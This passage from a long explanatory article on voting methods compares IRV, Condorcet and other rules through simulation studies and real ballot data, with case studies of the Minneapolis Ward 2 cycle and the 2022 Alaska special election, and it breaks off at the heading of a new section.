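The model represents voters and candidates as points in a plane. For any three candidates not on one line, the lines halfway between each pair meet at a point equally far from all three. These lines cut the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking, and the share of the voter cloud in a sector is the expected share of voters with that ranking. Plassmann and Tideman simulate an election by drawing the angles of the lines, and the distance between their meeting point and the centre of the cloud, from distributions fitted to the data.

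Whether a cycle is possible depends largely on the distance between the meeting point and the centre of the cloud, because all three contests are close only if that distance is small. With the fitted distribution, the distance is less than a sixth of its median in under 1 percent of elections.

If each voter then drew a ranking independently, the simulated results would vary less than real ones do. Plassmann and Tideman therefore add extra noise that moves many voters together. For a ranking with expected share *p* in an election with *n* voters, the variance of its actual share is

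$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{330+n}{331}$$

As *n* grows, this approaches *p*(1 − *p*)/331, so the results of a very large election vary as much as those of 331 independent voters. This is why the chance of a cycle levels off at 0.085 percent instead of falling to zero, as it would without the extra noise.

Plassmann and Tideman simulated 16 million elections and recorded how often 14 voting rules produced ties or any of nine paradoxes. Two Condorcet methods, Black's and Nanson's, generally had the fewest problems, especially with few voters. Nanson's method repeatedly drops candidates with below-average Borda scores. Plassmann and Tideman prefer Black's because it produces far fewer ties when the number of voters is even.

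Plurality, anti-plurality and Bucklin tended to do worst, especially in large electorates. Anti-plurality elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Bucklin counts first places and, if no candidate has a majority, adds second places, then third places and so on, until at least one does. The candidate with the highest total wins.

Plassmann and Tideman expect their estimates to be very close to the frequencies in actual three-candidate elections. This depends on future elections resembling the ones they used. Their spatial model cannot explain why the results look as they do, and another study tested it as a theory of how people vote and rejected it. Plassmann and Tideman accept that finding because they need the model only to produce the right distribution of results. They calibrated it to produce complete rankings, so it does not cover voters who leave candidates off their ballots.

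The model has been fitted only to three-candidate elections because the calculation is harder with four. Three candidates lie in a plane, and the expected shares are areas under a two-dimensional bell curve. Four candidates generally span three dimensions and have 24 possible rankings, so the shares become awkwardly shaped wedges of a three-dimensional bell curve. Plassmann and Tideman could easily simulate four-candidate elections, but they had no algorithm for finding the parameters that match real ones.

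This gap is serious because cycles become more common as candidates are added. With four candidates, the limit formula of Caizergues and colleagues gives a 17.5 percent chance that no Condorcet winner exists under IC and a 16.2 percent chance under IAC, but there is no comparable figure for the fitted model.

### How often IRV elects a weak candidate

Polarization can matter as much as the choice between IC and a spatial model. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, estimated how often IRV elects the weakest of three candidates. Ties aside, IRV never elects a Condorcet loser, who would lose the final round to anyone. They therefore used four other definitions of the weakest candidate:

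- the candidate with the lowest Borda score
- the candidate who comes last under Bucklin
- the candidate with the most last places
- the candidate with the lowest total utility, meaning the greatest total distance from the voters

McCune and Wilson calculated limits for large electorates under IC and IAC. For each spatial model they simulated 100,000 elections with 4,001 voters. Some of these models have one peak of opinion and others have two, and the candidates come from the same distribution as the voters. They also repeated the simulations giving each voter a 35 percent chance of casting a bullet vote, which ranks only one candidate. The table gives the percentage of elections in which IRV chose the weakest candidate and omits the results for Bucklin.

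| Model | Lowest Borda score | Most last places | Lowest utility | Lowest utility, with bullet votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC | 2.8 | 7.2 | – | – |
| IAC | 1.8 | 6.4 | – | – |
| One dimension, one peak | 1.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| One dimension, two equal peaks | 8.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 9.8 |
| One dimension, peaks of 60 and 40 percent | 1.7 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Two dimensions, one peak | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
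| Two dimensions, two equal peaks in each | 12.1 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 21.2 |
| Two dimensions, peaks of 60 and 40 percent in each | 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Most of the figures are below 5 percent. The highest come from electorates that are both sharply polarized and evenly balanced. In two dimensions, changing the balance from 50–50 to 60–40 cuts the rate for the lowest Borda score from 12.1 to 0.4 percent.

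In the two-dimensional model with equal peaks, bullet votes raise the rate for the lowest utility from 2.7 to 21.2 percent. But they lower the rate for the lowest Borda score from 12.1 to 0.3 percent, if unranked candidates share the remaining points equally.

A typical election suggests why. Suppose A and C split the right-wing voters, while B stands alone on the left, farther from the centre. C has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated. If all ballots are complete, most of C's votes pass to A, who narrowly beats B. A may still have the lowest Borda score because of the split on the right. If about a third of C's supporters rank nobody else, A receives fewer transfers and B can win, although B is farthest from the voters as a whole.

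The table has zeros because no voter on a line ranks the middle candidate last. The candidate with the most last places is therefore last on more than half of the ballots, which makes that candidate a Condorcet loser.

McCune and Wilson also examined ballots from 325 elections in Australia, 1,128 in Scotland and 401 in the United States. They ran IRV until three candidates remained and filled in second choices on the bullet votes in the same proportions as on other ballots with the same favourite. IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 0.3 percent of the Australian and American elections and 1.5 percent of the Scottish ones, less often than under IC or IAC.

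For the candidate with the most last places, the rates were 2.7 percent in the United States, 5.8 percent in Australia and 9.0 percent in Scotland. The Scottish rate is higher than the rate under IC or IAC. Most of the Scottish elections fill several seats, and parties often run more than one candidate. When McCune and Wilson kept only one candidate per party, the Scottish rate fell to 3.4 percent.

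### One survey, two conclusions

Researchers using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans, disagree about whether Condorcet methods elect more moderate winners than IRV. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, found that they do, often by a wide margin. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, found that most of the difference disappears when simulated voters behave more like real ones.

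Atkinson, Foley and Ganz placed voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5 according to how strongly they identified with a party. Strong Democrats went between −0.5 and −0.3, and other Democrats and people who leaned Democratic went between −0.3 and −0.1. People who leaned toward neither party went in the middle. They placed Republicans in the mirror-image positions. In most states this produced two large groups near the ends.

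They then simulated 100,000 elections per state, each with four randomly chosen voters as the candidates. Every voter knew the candidates' exact positions and ranked all four by distance. They counted a winner as moderate if the winner was close to the median voter, the one with half of the electorate on either side.

Under these assumptions, Condorcet methods could not do worse than IRV in the comparison. When voters and candidates are placed on a line and ballots are complete and accurate, the Condorcet winner is always the median voter's favourite, who is the candidate nearest the median. The simulations could therefore measure only how much farther from the median the IRV winner tends to be.

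McCune and colleagues changed both the electorate and the voters' behaviour. They argue that a strong Democrat is not necessarily on the far left, and that someone who identifies with neither party may not be a centrist. They therefore used a question that asks people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. The answers usually formed three peaks. To reproduce the more polarized setting, they also made a two-peaked version by moving many of the moderate voters toward the party they favoured.

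Next they tried three changes in behaviour:

- **Short ballots.** In one version, voters in four-candidate elections ranked only candidates within 0.26 of their own position. In another, they shortened their ballots at random, with a 34 percent chance of a bullet vote and a 20 percent chance of ranking two candidates. McCune and colleagues chose these values to match American elections, where about 35 percent of voters cast bullet votes.
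- **Abstention.** People voted only if some candidate was within 0.14 of them, which left turnout at just over 70 percent in most states.
- **Misperception.** Each voter misjudged each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction.

The table gives the winners' average distance from the median voter in two-peaked electorates with four candidates, averaged over the 50 states and the District of Columbia.

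| Voters' behaviour | Condorcet winner | IRV winner | How much farther the IRV winner is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes, with complete and accurate rankings | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Ballots shortened by distance | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Ballots shortened at random | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
| Misperception | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
| Shortening by distance, abstention and misperception | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

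Short ballots account for most of the change, and misperception for almost none. The gap closes because Condorcet winners become less moderate, while IRV winners stay about where they were. For example, a voter at −0.4 prefers a centrist at 0 to a conservative at 0.3. If the voter ranks only candidates within 0.26, the ballot includes neither, and the centrist loses a vote against the conservative. Voters on the far right withhold their support from the centrist in the same way. When voters shorten their ballots at random, many of those on the far left and right still rank the centrist, so more of the gap remains.

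The size of the effect also depends on the electorate. With two peaks and three candidates, the gap falls only from 16 to about 10 percent when all three changes apply. With three peaks, it falls from 11 to 3 percent for three candidates and from 30 to 8 percent for four. With two peaks, four candidates and ideal voters, the gap is 41 percent in Michigan but only 14 percent in Vermont.

The two methods can elect different people even when the gap between them is small. In one simulation of Michigan with all three changes, IRV and the Condorcet method chose different winners about 35 percent of the time, even though their winners were about equally moderate on average. In the real elections that Flanigan and Volić summarise, the two methods agree more than 99 percent of the time. Even the version that McCune and colleagues call "Most Realistic" therefore produces far more disagreement than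 real elections do. This is probably because picking candidates at random from the electorate makes for closer contests than real elections, many of which have a clear favourite.

McCune and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data to justify the size of the misperceptions, and that other realistic models might restore the gap. Their cutoffs also come from elections held under IRV. Voters might rank more candidates under a Condorcet method, which would support the assumptions of Atkinson, Foley and Ganz. McCune and colleagues doubt this, because many voters submit short ballots under IRV even though they have no real incentive to. Candidates might even encourage bullet votes under a Condorcet method, since ranking a rival second can help that rival win.

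Flanigan and Volić take the disagreement as a reason to build more real-world behaviour into simulations. Volić also co-wrote the reply. The disagreement also supports a narrower conclusion, that the large advantage of Condorcet methods in the first study depended heavily on voters ranking candidates they disliked.

A third group used a different survey and found that Condorcet methods did consistently better than other rules. In *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) simulated more than half a million US Senate elections for the research firm Mathematica, using data from the American National Election Studies. They compared eight rules on resistance to spoilers and on whether the winners were centrist, representative and preferred by a majority. They varied party loyalty, polarization, the type of primary, the number of candidates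 and whether voters submitted short ballots. Plurality and IRV came last on every measure.

Short ballots therefore don't remove the advantage of Condorcet methods in every model. The results of McCune and colleagues suggest that it matters which voters leave candidates out, not only how many do. The two studies also measure different things. Measuring whether a majority prefers the winner favours Condorcet methods from the start, because it is close to the definition of a Condorcet winner.

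The Mathematica findings on spoilers also depend on how spoilers are defined. Zhang and colleagues report that Copeland's method was the only rule not vulnerable to spoilers, but it sometimes broke the no-spoiler axiom in the simulations by Brandt and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used a different model of voters and tested a weaker condition, local independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their simulations leave out strategy by voters and candidates, mistakes on ballots, and endorsements.

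### Which models researchers use

*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) reviews the election experiments in papers from three major AI conferences, most published between 2010 and 2023. Of the 130 papers that used ranked ballots, 54.6 percent used IC for at least some results, and 16.2 percent used only IC. The Mallows model appeared in 28.5 percent, spatial models in 20 percent and the urn model in 15.3 percent. Only 13.8 percent used real data alone, most often from PrefLib, where the most popular dataset was a survey about sushi. These figures describe computer science and may not hold for political science or economics.

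Boehmer and colleagues find it "a bit worrisome" that so many papers rely on IC alone. They still consider IC useful for comparison because it has no parameters, so every study that uses it draws from the same distribution. They also found that more papers had begun to combine several sources of data.

Some models produce nearly the same elections, so using several does not guarantee variety. IC and IAC differ noticeably with three candidates but become very similar as the number of candidates grows. With eight candidates there are 40,320 possible rankings. The chance that the first two voters agree is 1 in 40,320 under IC and about 2 in 40,321 under IAC, so under either model 100 voters will usually all have different rankings.

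The Mallows model has the opposite problem, because the same parameter value can describe very different electorates. With φ = 1/2 and three candidates, a voter on average disagrees with the central ranking on 60 percent as many pairs of candidates as a voter who ranks at random. With ten candidates, the figure is 32 percent. A researcher who adds candidates while keeping φ fixed therefore also makes the voters more alike, and may mistake one effect for the other. Boehmer and colleagues recommend fixing the relative amount of disagreement and calculating φ from it.

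Szufa and colleagues developed the "map of elections" to show how varied a collection of elections is. To compare two elections of the same size, they count how many swaps of neighbouring candidates would turn the ballots of one into those of the other. The names of the candidates and the order of the voters don't matter, so they match the candidates and voters of the two elections in the way that requires the fewest swaps. After comparing every pair, they plot the elections as points on a plane so that similar ones lie close together.

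Three artificial elections serve as landmarks. In the first, all voters agree. In the second, two equal groups have exactly opposite rankings. The third comes as close as possible to containing every ranking once. IC elections lie near the third, while Mallows elections form a path from the third to the first.

A researcher can put simulated and real elections on the same map and look for areas that the simulations miss. For realistic data, Boehmer and colleagues suggest models that fall between complete agreement, complete variety and spatial elections with at least two dimensions. They also recommend less realistic models for covering as many kinds of election as possible.

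The map shows which kinds of election a study includes, but a crowded area may represent elections that rarely happen. Changing one ballot can change the winner while barely moving the election on the map, so neighbouring points may differ on whether a rule breaks an axiom. The map also requires a lot of computation, and the one Boehmer and colleagues present uses elections with only 8 candidates and 96 voters.

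### When models agree

Some findings hold across different models. Plurality was among the worst rules in Plassmann and Tideman's fitted model and in Mathematica's simulations. In the simulations by McCune and colleagues, its winners were on average the farthest from the median voter under all six assumptions about voters' behaviour. These studies used different data and measured different things, so a peculiarity of one model is unlikely to explain plurality's poor record. They agree that plurality does poorly relative to other rules, but this does not establish how often it violates an axiom. That rate can differ between models as much as the chance of a cycle does.

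How well Bucklin performs depends on the measure. It was one of the three worst rules for ties and paradoxes in Plassmann and Tideman's elections. In the two-peaked, four-candidate simulations with all three changes in behaviour, Bucklin's winners were the most moderate on average in 29 states, Borda's in 21, and those of Condorcet methods in none. So someone who cares mainly about moderate winners could prefer a rule that someone worried about paradoxes would reject, even if both accepted the same model.

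Agreement between models is also weak evidence for any assumption they share. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz simulated electorates for every state, but every simulated voter submitted a complete ranking. Adding more states could not have shown how much the result depended on complete rankings. Most of the other models discussed here likewise assume that voters rank candidates sincerely and that candidates don't change their positions in response to the voting rule. If either assumption is wrong, the models may all err in the same direction.

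## How often do majority cycles occur in real electorates?

An election with a cycle at the top has no Condorcet winner, so no rule can violate the Condorcet winner axiom in it. Anyone testing the axiom on real elections therefore first needs to know how many have such cycles. Models cannot settle this, because their predictions for three candidates differ about a hundredfold.

### A cycle in Minneapolis

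In 2021, Ward 2 in Minneapolis elected a city council member by IRV. Of the five candidates, three each beat both of the remaining two head to head: Cam Gordon (the Green incumbent), Yusra Arab (a Democrat) and Robin Wonsley Worlobah (a democratic socialist). *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives the ballots with the two weakest candidates removed.

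| First choice | Gordon second | Arab second | Worlobah second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon | – | 801 | 1,177 | 822 | 2,800 |
| Arab | 908 | – | 756 | 1,572 | 3,236 |
| Worlobah | 1,299 | 1,088 | – | 492 | 2,879 |

A ballot that ranks one candidate and omits another counts as a preference for the first. Arab therefore has the support of 3,236 first-choice voters against Gordon, plus the 1,088 who put Worlobah first and Arab second. The three contests come out as follows:

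- Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099.
- Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635.
- Worlobah beats Arab by 4,056 to 4,037.

Under IRV, Gordon dropped out with the fewest first places and Worlobah won the last round.

Condorcet methods disagree about who should win here. Arab's defeat is the smallest when measured by margin (19 votes), but Worlobah's is the smallest when measured by the number of voters who preferred the opponent (3,708). Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, report that three established Condorcet methods choose Worlobah, while their own method, adapted from the PageRank algorithm for ranking web pages, chooses Arab.

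The cycle is also fragile. The 822 voters who ranked only Gordon expressed no preference between Worlobah and Arab. If they had split 421 to 401 in Arab's favour, Arab would have beaten both rivals. Worlobah beats both rivals on the 6,029 ballots that rank at least two of the three candidates, so the cycle exists only because of the ballots that rank just one.

### Counts from ranked ballots

Graham-Squire and McCune examined 182 American IRV elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. Only Ward 2 lacked a Condorcet winner. The rate among all IRV elections would be lower, because they excluded elections in which a candidate had a first-place majority and was therefore the Condorcet winner.

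Todd and Volić counted elections without a Condorcet winner in several larger collections.

| Collection | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| American public offices, 2004–2024 | 510 | 2 (0.4%) |
| American Psychological Association officers, 1998–2021 | 28 | 0 |
| Scottish councils, mostly 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |
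| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The second American case is a 2022 school board race in Oakland. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

Some of the elections in the last column may have a tied contest instead of a cycle. Two of the 14 Scottish elections end in a tie under minimax (also called MaxiMin), which suggests that two leading candidates tied head-to-head. Ties probably matter more in the online polls, which are much smaller. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. In the models too, a Condorcet winner is more likely to be missing when there are few voters and many options, so the 26 percent is weak evidence about public elections with thousands of voters.

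### National elections

Few countries elect their parliaments or presidents with ranked ballots, so researchers rely on surveys to learn how voters would rank the parties. In 2014, Adrian van Deemen reviewed 47 studies covering 265 elections and concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) cover almost as many in a single study, with 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021.

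Barbaro and Kurella used data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a project that puts the same questions to voters in many countries after national elections. Respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings of 424,413 people into rankings. Someone who gives A two points, B four and C one has the ranking BAC. If a respondent gave two parties the same rating, neither gained a vote in the contest between them. If a respondent rated only one of two parties, Barbaro and Kurella assumed that the respondent preferred the rated party.

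In the raw data, a cycle left one presidential election (Peru, 2011) and no parliamentary elections without a Condorcet winner. A few other cycles occurred among parties ranked below a Condorcet winner, but only five of the 8,099 possible groups of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 bootstrap samples for each election to see whether sampling error could have hidden cycles. In 198 of the parliamentary and 34 of the presidential elections, no sample contained a cycle that removed the Condorcet winner. Even for the Peruvian presidential election, about three quarters of the samples had no cycle.

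They then varied their assumptions:

- **Weights.** For some elections the survey provides weights that correct for under-represented groups of voters. With these weights, the Peruvian cycle disappeared from all 10,000 samples, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 percent of them. In Croatia in 2007, weighting had the opposite effect and produced cycles in 11.4 percent of the samples.
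- **Tied ratings.** Adding a random amount of up to 1.1 points in either direction to every rating broke nearly all the ties. For Iceland's 2003 election, the share of samples with cycles had been 11 percent, and with the ties broken it was only 2 percent. Four elections had cycles in more than 5 percent of the randomly altered data sets, including Peru in 2011. This test can also reverse a real preference if the two ratings are close.
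- **Missing ratings.** Replacing each missing rating with the median of the other respondents' ratings sometimes changed who the Condorcet winner was, but hardly changed how often cycles occurred.

Barbaro and Kurella's *Electronic supplementary material* (2025) lists cyclic shares of 8.2 percent of samples for Hong Kong in 2012 and 7.8 percent for Latvia in 2018, although the article describes Peru and Iceland as the only parliamentary elections with a noteworthy share. The shares for Hong Kong and Latvia are still far too low to show that either election had a cycle.

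Close contests alone do not make a cycle likely. In the Dutch survey of 2017, the liberal party D66 led the conservative VVD by 342 to 327 and the green party GroenLinks by 309 to 274, while the VVD led GroenLinks by 376 to 368. A cycle would most easily arise if GroenLinks overtook the VVD and the VVD overtook D66. But of the 368 respondents who preferred GroenLinks to the VVD, 268 also preferred D66 to the VVD, and only 50 preferred the VVD to D66. A sample with more respondents who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD would therefore usually show a larger D66 lead over the VVD as well.

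The supplement reports cycles in 0.01 percent of the Dutch samples, which looks too low. A normal approximation based on the published counts gives roughly 2 percent, still well below the 10 percent expected if the two reversals were independent. The gap between the reported figure and the approximation is a reason to treat the smallest bootstrap figures with caution.

Barbaro and Kurella also treated each country as a single district, so they could not detect cycles among the candidates in a constituency. All the surveys took place after the election, and Desai and Kalandrakis (2022) warn in *The Core of the Party System* that respondents may exaggerate their liking for successful parties, which could make a Condorcet winner appear stronger than it was.

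### Reported exceptions

Barbaro and Kurella found only two national elections in the earlier literature that probably had a cycle: Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. Part of the evidence for Denmark is a poll that Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) analysed in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate*. Respondents compared possible prime ministers two at a time, and the majorities formed a cycle. This is direct evidence that a large electorate can have cyclic preferences, although the question was about prime ministers, not the parties on the ballot.

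The American case is weaker. Potthoff and Munger (2021), in *Condorcet Loser in 2016*, used survey ratings of Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Gary Johnson and Jill Stein. They concluded that Johnson may have been the Condorcet winner, but that there may have been no clear-cut winner. Their firmer finding is that Trump was apparently the Condorcet loser.

Barbaro and Kurella could not check either case. Their data begin in 1996, and they had to exclude the American presidential elections because the survey asked for ratings of only two candidates.

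### Missing winners without cycles

Desai and Kalandrakis seem to contradict Barbaro and Kurella, although both pairs used the same survey project. Desai and Kalandrakis tested 1,176 parties in 196 election surveys, and in 113 of the surveys they could reject the hypothesis that any party was a Condorcet winner. In the journal version (Desai and Kalandrakis 2025), they conclude that a Condorcet winner exists in 13.8 percent of the surveys and could exist in at most 42.3 percent.

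The two studies disagree mainly because of how they treat voters who like two parties equally. Suppose 45 percent prefer A to B, 35 percent prefer B to A, and 20 percent are indifferent. For Barbaro and Kurella, A beats B by 45 to 35. Desai and Kalandrakis require more than half of all respondents to prefer A, so A does not beat B. Under their rule, a party can therefore fail to be a Condorcet winner because many people are indifferent, even if there is no cycle.

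They also tested for "core" parties, which no other party defeats. Indifference helps a party qualify, and in the example both A and B are undefeated. They could not rule out a core party in any of the 196 surveys, and the journal version also reports that the core is never empty.

This does not independently confirm that cycles are rare, because the standard for a defeat is so high. In the Ward 2 cycle, the largest winning vote was Arab's 4,324 against Gordon, only 48.5 percent of the 8,915 ballots. If unranked candidates count as tied, none of the three candidates defeats another by this standard, so all three are in the core and the cycle disappears.

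McDonald, Budge and Best (2012) took a third approach in *Electoral Majorities, Political Parties, and Collective Representation* and found a Condorcet-winning party in each of 12 countries. Desai and Kalandrakis point out that this study inferred preferences from how likely people said they were to vote for each party. A voter may like a small party best but be more likely to vote for a larger one. The two studies reach different conclusions about Condorcet winners in more than half of the 12 countries.

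### Rankings from outside politics

In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) assembled 7,582 "elections" from sports results, music charts and rankings of cities, countries and universities. In a Formula 1 season, for example, the drivers are the candidates and each race is a voter. To make the sources comparable, Boehmer and Schaar drew smaller elections from them, each with 15 candidates and 30 voters.

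In 86 percent of these elections, one candidate beats all the others. In another 8 percent, some candidate is unbeaten but ties with at least one other. In the remaining 6 percent, every candidate loses to somebody, so there must be a cycle. This rate is higher than in any of the collections of public elections, but 15 candidates allow many more possible cycles than the five or six in a typical public election.

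The frequency of majority cycles varies a lot with the source of the data. Only 37 percent of the elections drawn from the city rankings have a candidate who beats all the others. The voters in these elections are twelve measures of the quality of life, some of which conflict. Large cities, for instance, tend to have good access to health care but more pollution.

### Are voters' preferences one-dimensional?

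A common explanation for the rarity of cycles is that most voters judge parties and candidates on a left–right scale. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago gives this as a reason to expect a Condorcet winner in virtually every partisan election. In the ideal case, preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates can be placed in one order where each voter likes candidates less the farther they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. Single-peaked preferences rule out cycles, as in the spatial models on a line.

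Real preferences are not single-peaked in this strict sense. Barbaro and Kurella note that practically every possible ranking occurs in large data sets. Boehmer and Schaar knew of only one earlier study that had measured how far real elections are from being single-peaked, and it found that most are far from it.

The pattern can still hold approximately. Of the Dutch respondents who placed one of the three parties strictly last, only 19 percent put D66, the party in the middle, there. The Ward 2 ballots fit the pattern much less well. Among those that rank at least two of the three leading candidates, Worlobah is last on 28 percent, Gordon on 31 percent and Arab on 41 percent, so none of them was a middle candidate whom few voters ranked last.

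An approximate pattern can be enough to prevent a cycle. Suppose that all rankings are complete, and that majorities prefer A to B and B to C. Voters with the ranking ABC belong to both majorities, those with CBA belong to neither, and everyone else belongs to exactly one. The two majorities add up to more than the whole electorate, so ABC voters must outnumber CBA voters. If a majority also prefers C to A, which completes a cycle, then by the same argument BCA voters must outnumber ACB voters, and CAB voters must outnumber BAC voters. Each candidate is last in one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. So if few voters rank a centrist last, and each ranking with the centrist last has fewer voters than its reverse, there can be no cycle among the three.

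Ideology clearly influences the ratings. Barbaro and Kurella compared 1.76 million ratings with the distance between respondent and party on a left–right scale. Each additional unit of distance was associated with a rating 2.3 points lower on average, and distance explained about half of the variation in ratings. The effect seems to be much stronger in some elections than in others, because their estimates show a standard deviation of 1.6 points around that average, although they describe the effect as similar across elections.

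Other evidence counts against a single dimension. Barbaro and Kurella found that three underlying factors best described the ratings in 49 percent of the elections, and two did in another 34 percent. Desai and Kalandrakis found that parties closer to the left–right median were only slightly more likely to be core parties or Condorcet winners, and that being the median party brought no extra advantage.

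More dimensions need not produce cycles, because voters choose among only a few parties. If every conceivable policy were an option, almost any position in two or more dimensions would lose to some alternative. Desai and Kalandrakis give an example with five voters and four parties on a plane. One party beats the other three, and still does if the parties or voters move slightly, even though a majority would prefer a hypothetical fifth party at another point. Plassmann and Tideman's fitted model also has two dimensions, with voters in a single round cloud, and produces almost no cycles. A roughly centred electorate and a short list of parties may therefore explain the survey results better than a single left–right line. Neither condition holds for the city rankings, where 15 candidates are ranked by measures that often conflict.

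## How often do real elections pass over the Condorcet winner or turn on a spoiler?

Majority cycles are rare in public elections, so nearly every election has a Condorcet winner, but the voting rule may not elect that candidate. When it elects someone else, it usually violates the no-spoiler axiom too, because the Condorcet winner would win if only those two candidates ran. Both failures occurred in Alaska in August 2022.

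### The Alaska special election

Alaska held the election to fill its only US House seat after Don Young, the Republican incumbent, died. It was the state's first election under IRV. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune list the ballots, excluding write-in candidates.

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
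|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,070 | 15,478 | 11,262 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,078 | – | 3,659 | 21,237 | 58,974 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,647 | – | 23,733 | 75,787 |

No candidate won more than half of the 188,571 first-choice votes. Begich had the fewest and was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,070 went to Palin, 15,478 went to Peltola, and 11,262 ranked nobody else. Peltola beat Palin in the final round by 91,265 to 86,044.

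The head-to-head totals come from the same table. For example, Begich's total against Peltola is the 53,810 voters who ranked Begich first plus the 34,078 who ranked Palin first and Begich second.

- Begich beats Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446.
- Begich beats Palin by 101,217 to 63,621.
- Peltola beats Palin by 91,265 to 86,044.

Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner, even though he had the fewest first-choice votes. Of the Palin and Peltola voters who gave a second choice, 91 percent chose Begich. Critics of IRV call this pattern a "center squeeze," in which a candidate whom most voters find acceptable is eliminated early because too few rank that candidate first.

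The text of Graham-Squire and McCune's preprint gives Begich 93,052 votes against Peltola, which does not follow from their table. This is probably a slip, since adding the 34,078 ballots to Palin's first places instead of Begich's gives exactly that total. The ballot table in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) differs slightly and gives Begich 87,989 votes to Peltola's 79,434. Begich beats Peltola on any of these figures.

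The result is also fairly robust to the rankings missing from short ballots. The 21,237 voters who ranked only Palin expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola. About 70 percent of them would have had to prefer Peltola, the Democrat, for her to tie Begich. Begich's lead over Palin is larger than the number of ballots that rank only Peltola, so completing those ballots could not reverse it.

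If Palin had not run, and voters had kept the other two in the same order, 34,078 of her ballots would have gone to Begich and 3,659 to Peltola. Begich would have won by 87,888 to 79,446, so Palin was a spoiler. Removing Begich would not have changed the winner. Palin is also a spoiler under plurality, which elects Peltola on these ballots but Begich without Palin. IRV also violated monotonicity and participation in this election.

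If 2,583 of the Palin supporters who ranked Begich second had ranked him first, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola, whose win was the outcome they liked least. Graham-Squire and McCune consider this the only election in their database where voters might have foreseen that such a move would help.

Alaska voted on the same seat again in November, with the same three candidates and a fourth who received less than 2 percent. Palin again finished ahead of Begich, by about 5,000 votes, so there was little sign that Republican voters had changed tactics. But Peltola had gained support, probably because turnout was higher, and was now the Condorcet winner. IRV elected her, and none of the August failures recurred.

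### Two failures in 181 elections

Alaska's August election is one of the 182 in Graham-Squire and McCune's database, which excludes elections with a first-round majority. Neither failure can occur when a candidate has a first-round majority, because that candidate wins under IRV no matter which losers drop out.

IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of the 181 elections that had one, or 1.1 percent. One was the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. When three candidates remained, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,297 first-place votes, the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss had 2,982 and the Democrat Andy Montroll had 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But Montroll would have won head-to-head against Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and against Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Wright was the spoiler, because Montroll would have won if Wright had not run.

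Graham-Squire and McCune found a spoiler in three elections, or 1.6 percent. The third was the Minneapolis Ward 2 election, the one with the majority cycle, where Gordon would have beaten Worlobah if Arab had not run.

Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 elections had a first-round majority. Including them would lower the spoiler rate to about 1.1 percent or less. The counts are also too small to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If the 181 elections were a random sample, two Condorcet failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 4 percent. Todd and Volić, who worked with 538 American elections, describe the same two failures and no others.

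Finding a Condorcet failure takes only a few head-to-head counts, but searching for spoilers can be much harder. The 2013 election for mayor of Minneapolis had 35 candidates, so there are more than 17 billion ways to remove one or more of the 34 losers. Graham-Squire and McCune tried removing each loser alone in every election. In elections with many candidates, they also tried removing pairs of losers (561 pairs in Minneapolis). If there were more than twelve candidates, they also ran IRV until ten remained and searched that smaller election, where the nine losers form only 511 sets.

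Any spoiler found in the smaller election is also a spoiler in the full one, because removing those losers along with everyone already eliminated changes the original winner too. The search can miss larger sets that include some of the weaker candidates and leave others in the race, so three is the minimum number of elections with spoilers. In any election it missed, IRV must have chosen the Condorcet winner, since the three elections where IRV did not are already counted. Removing the spoilers must also leave at least three candidates, because the Condorcet winner wins every two-candidate contest.

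### The largest collection of ballots

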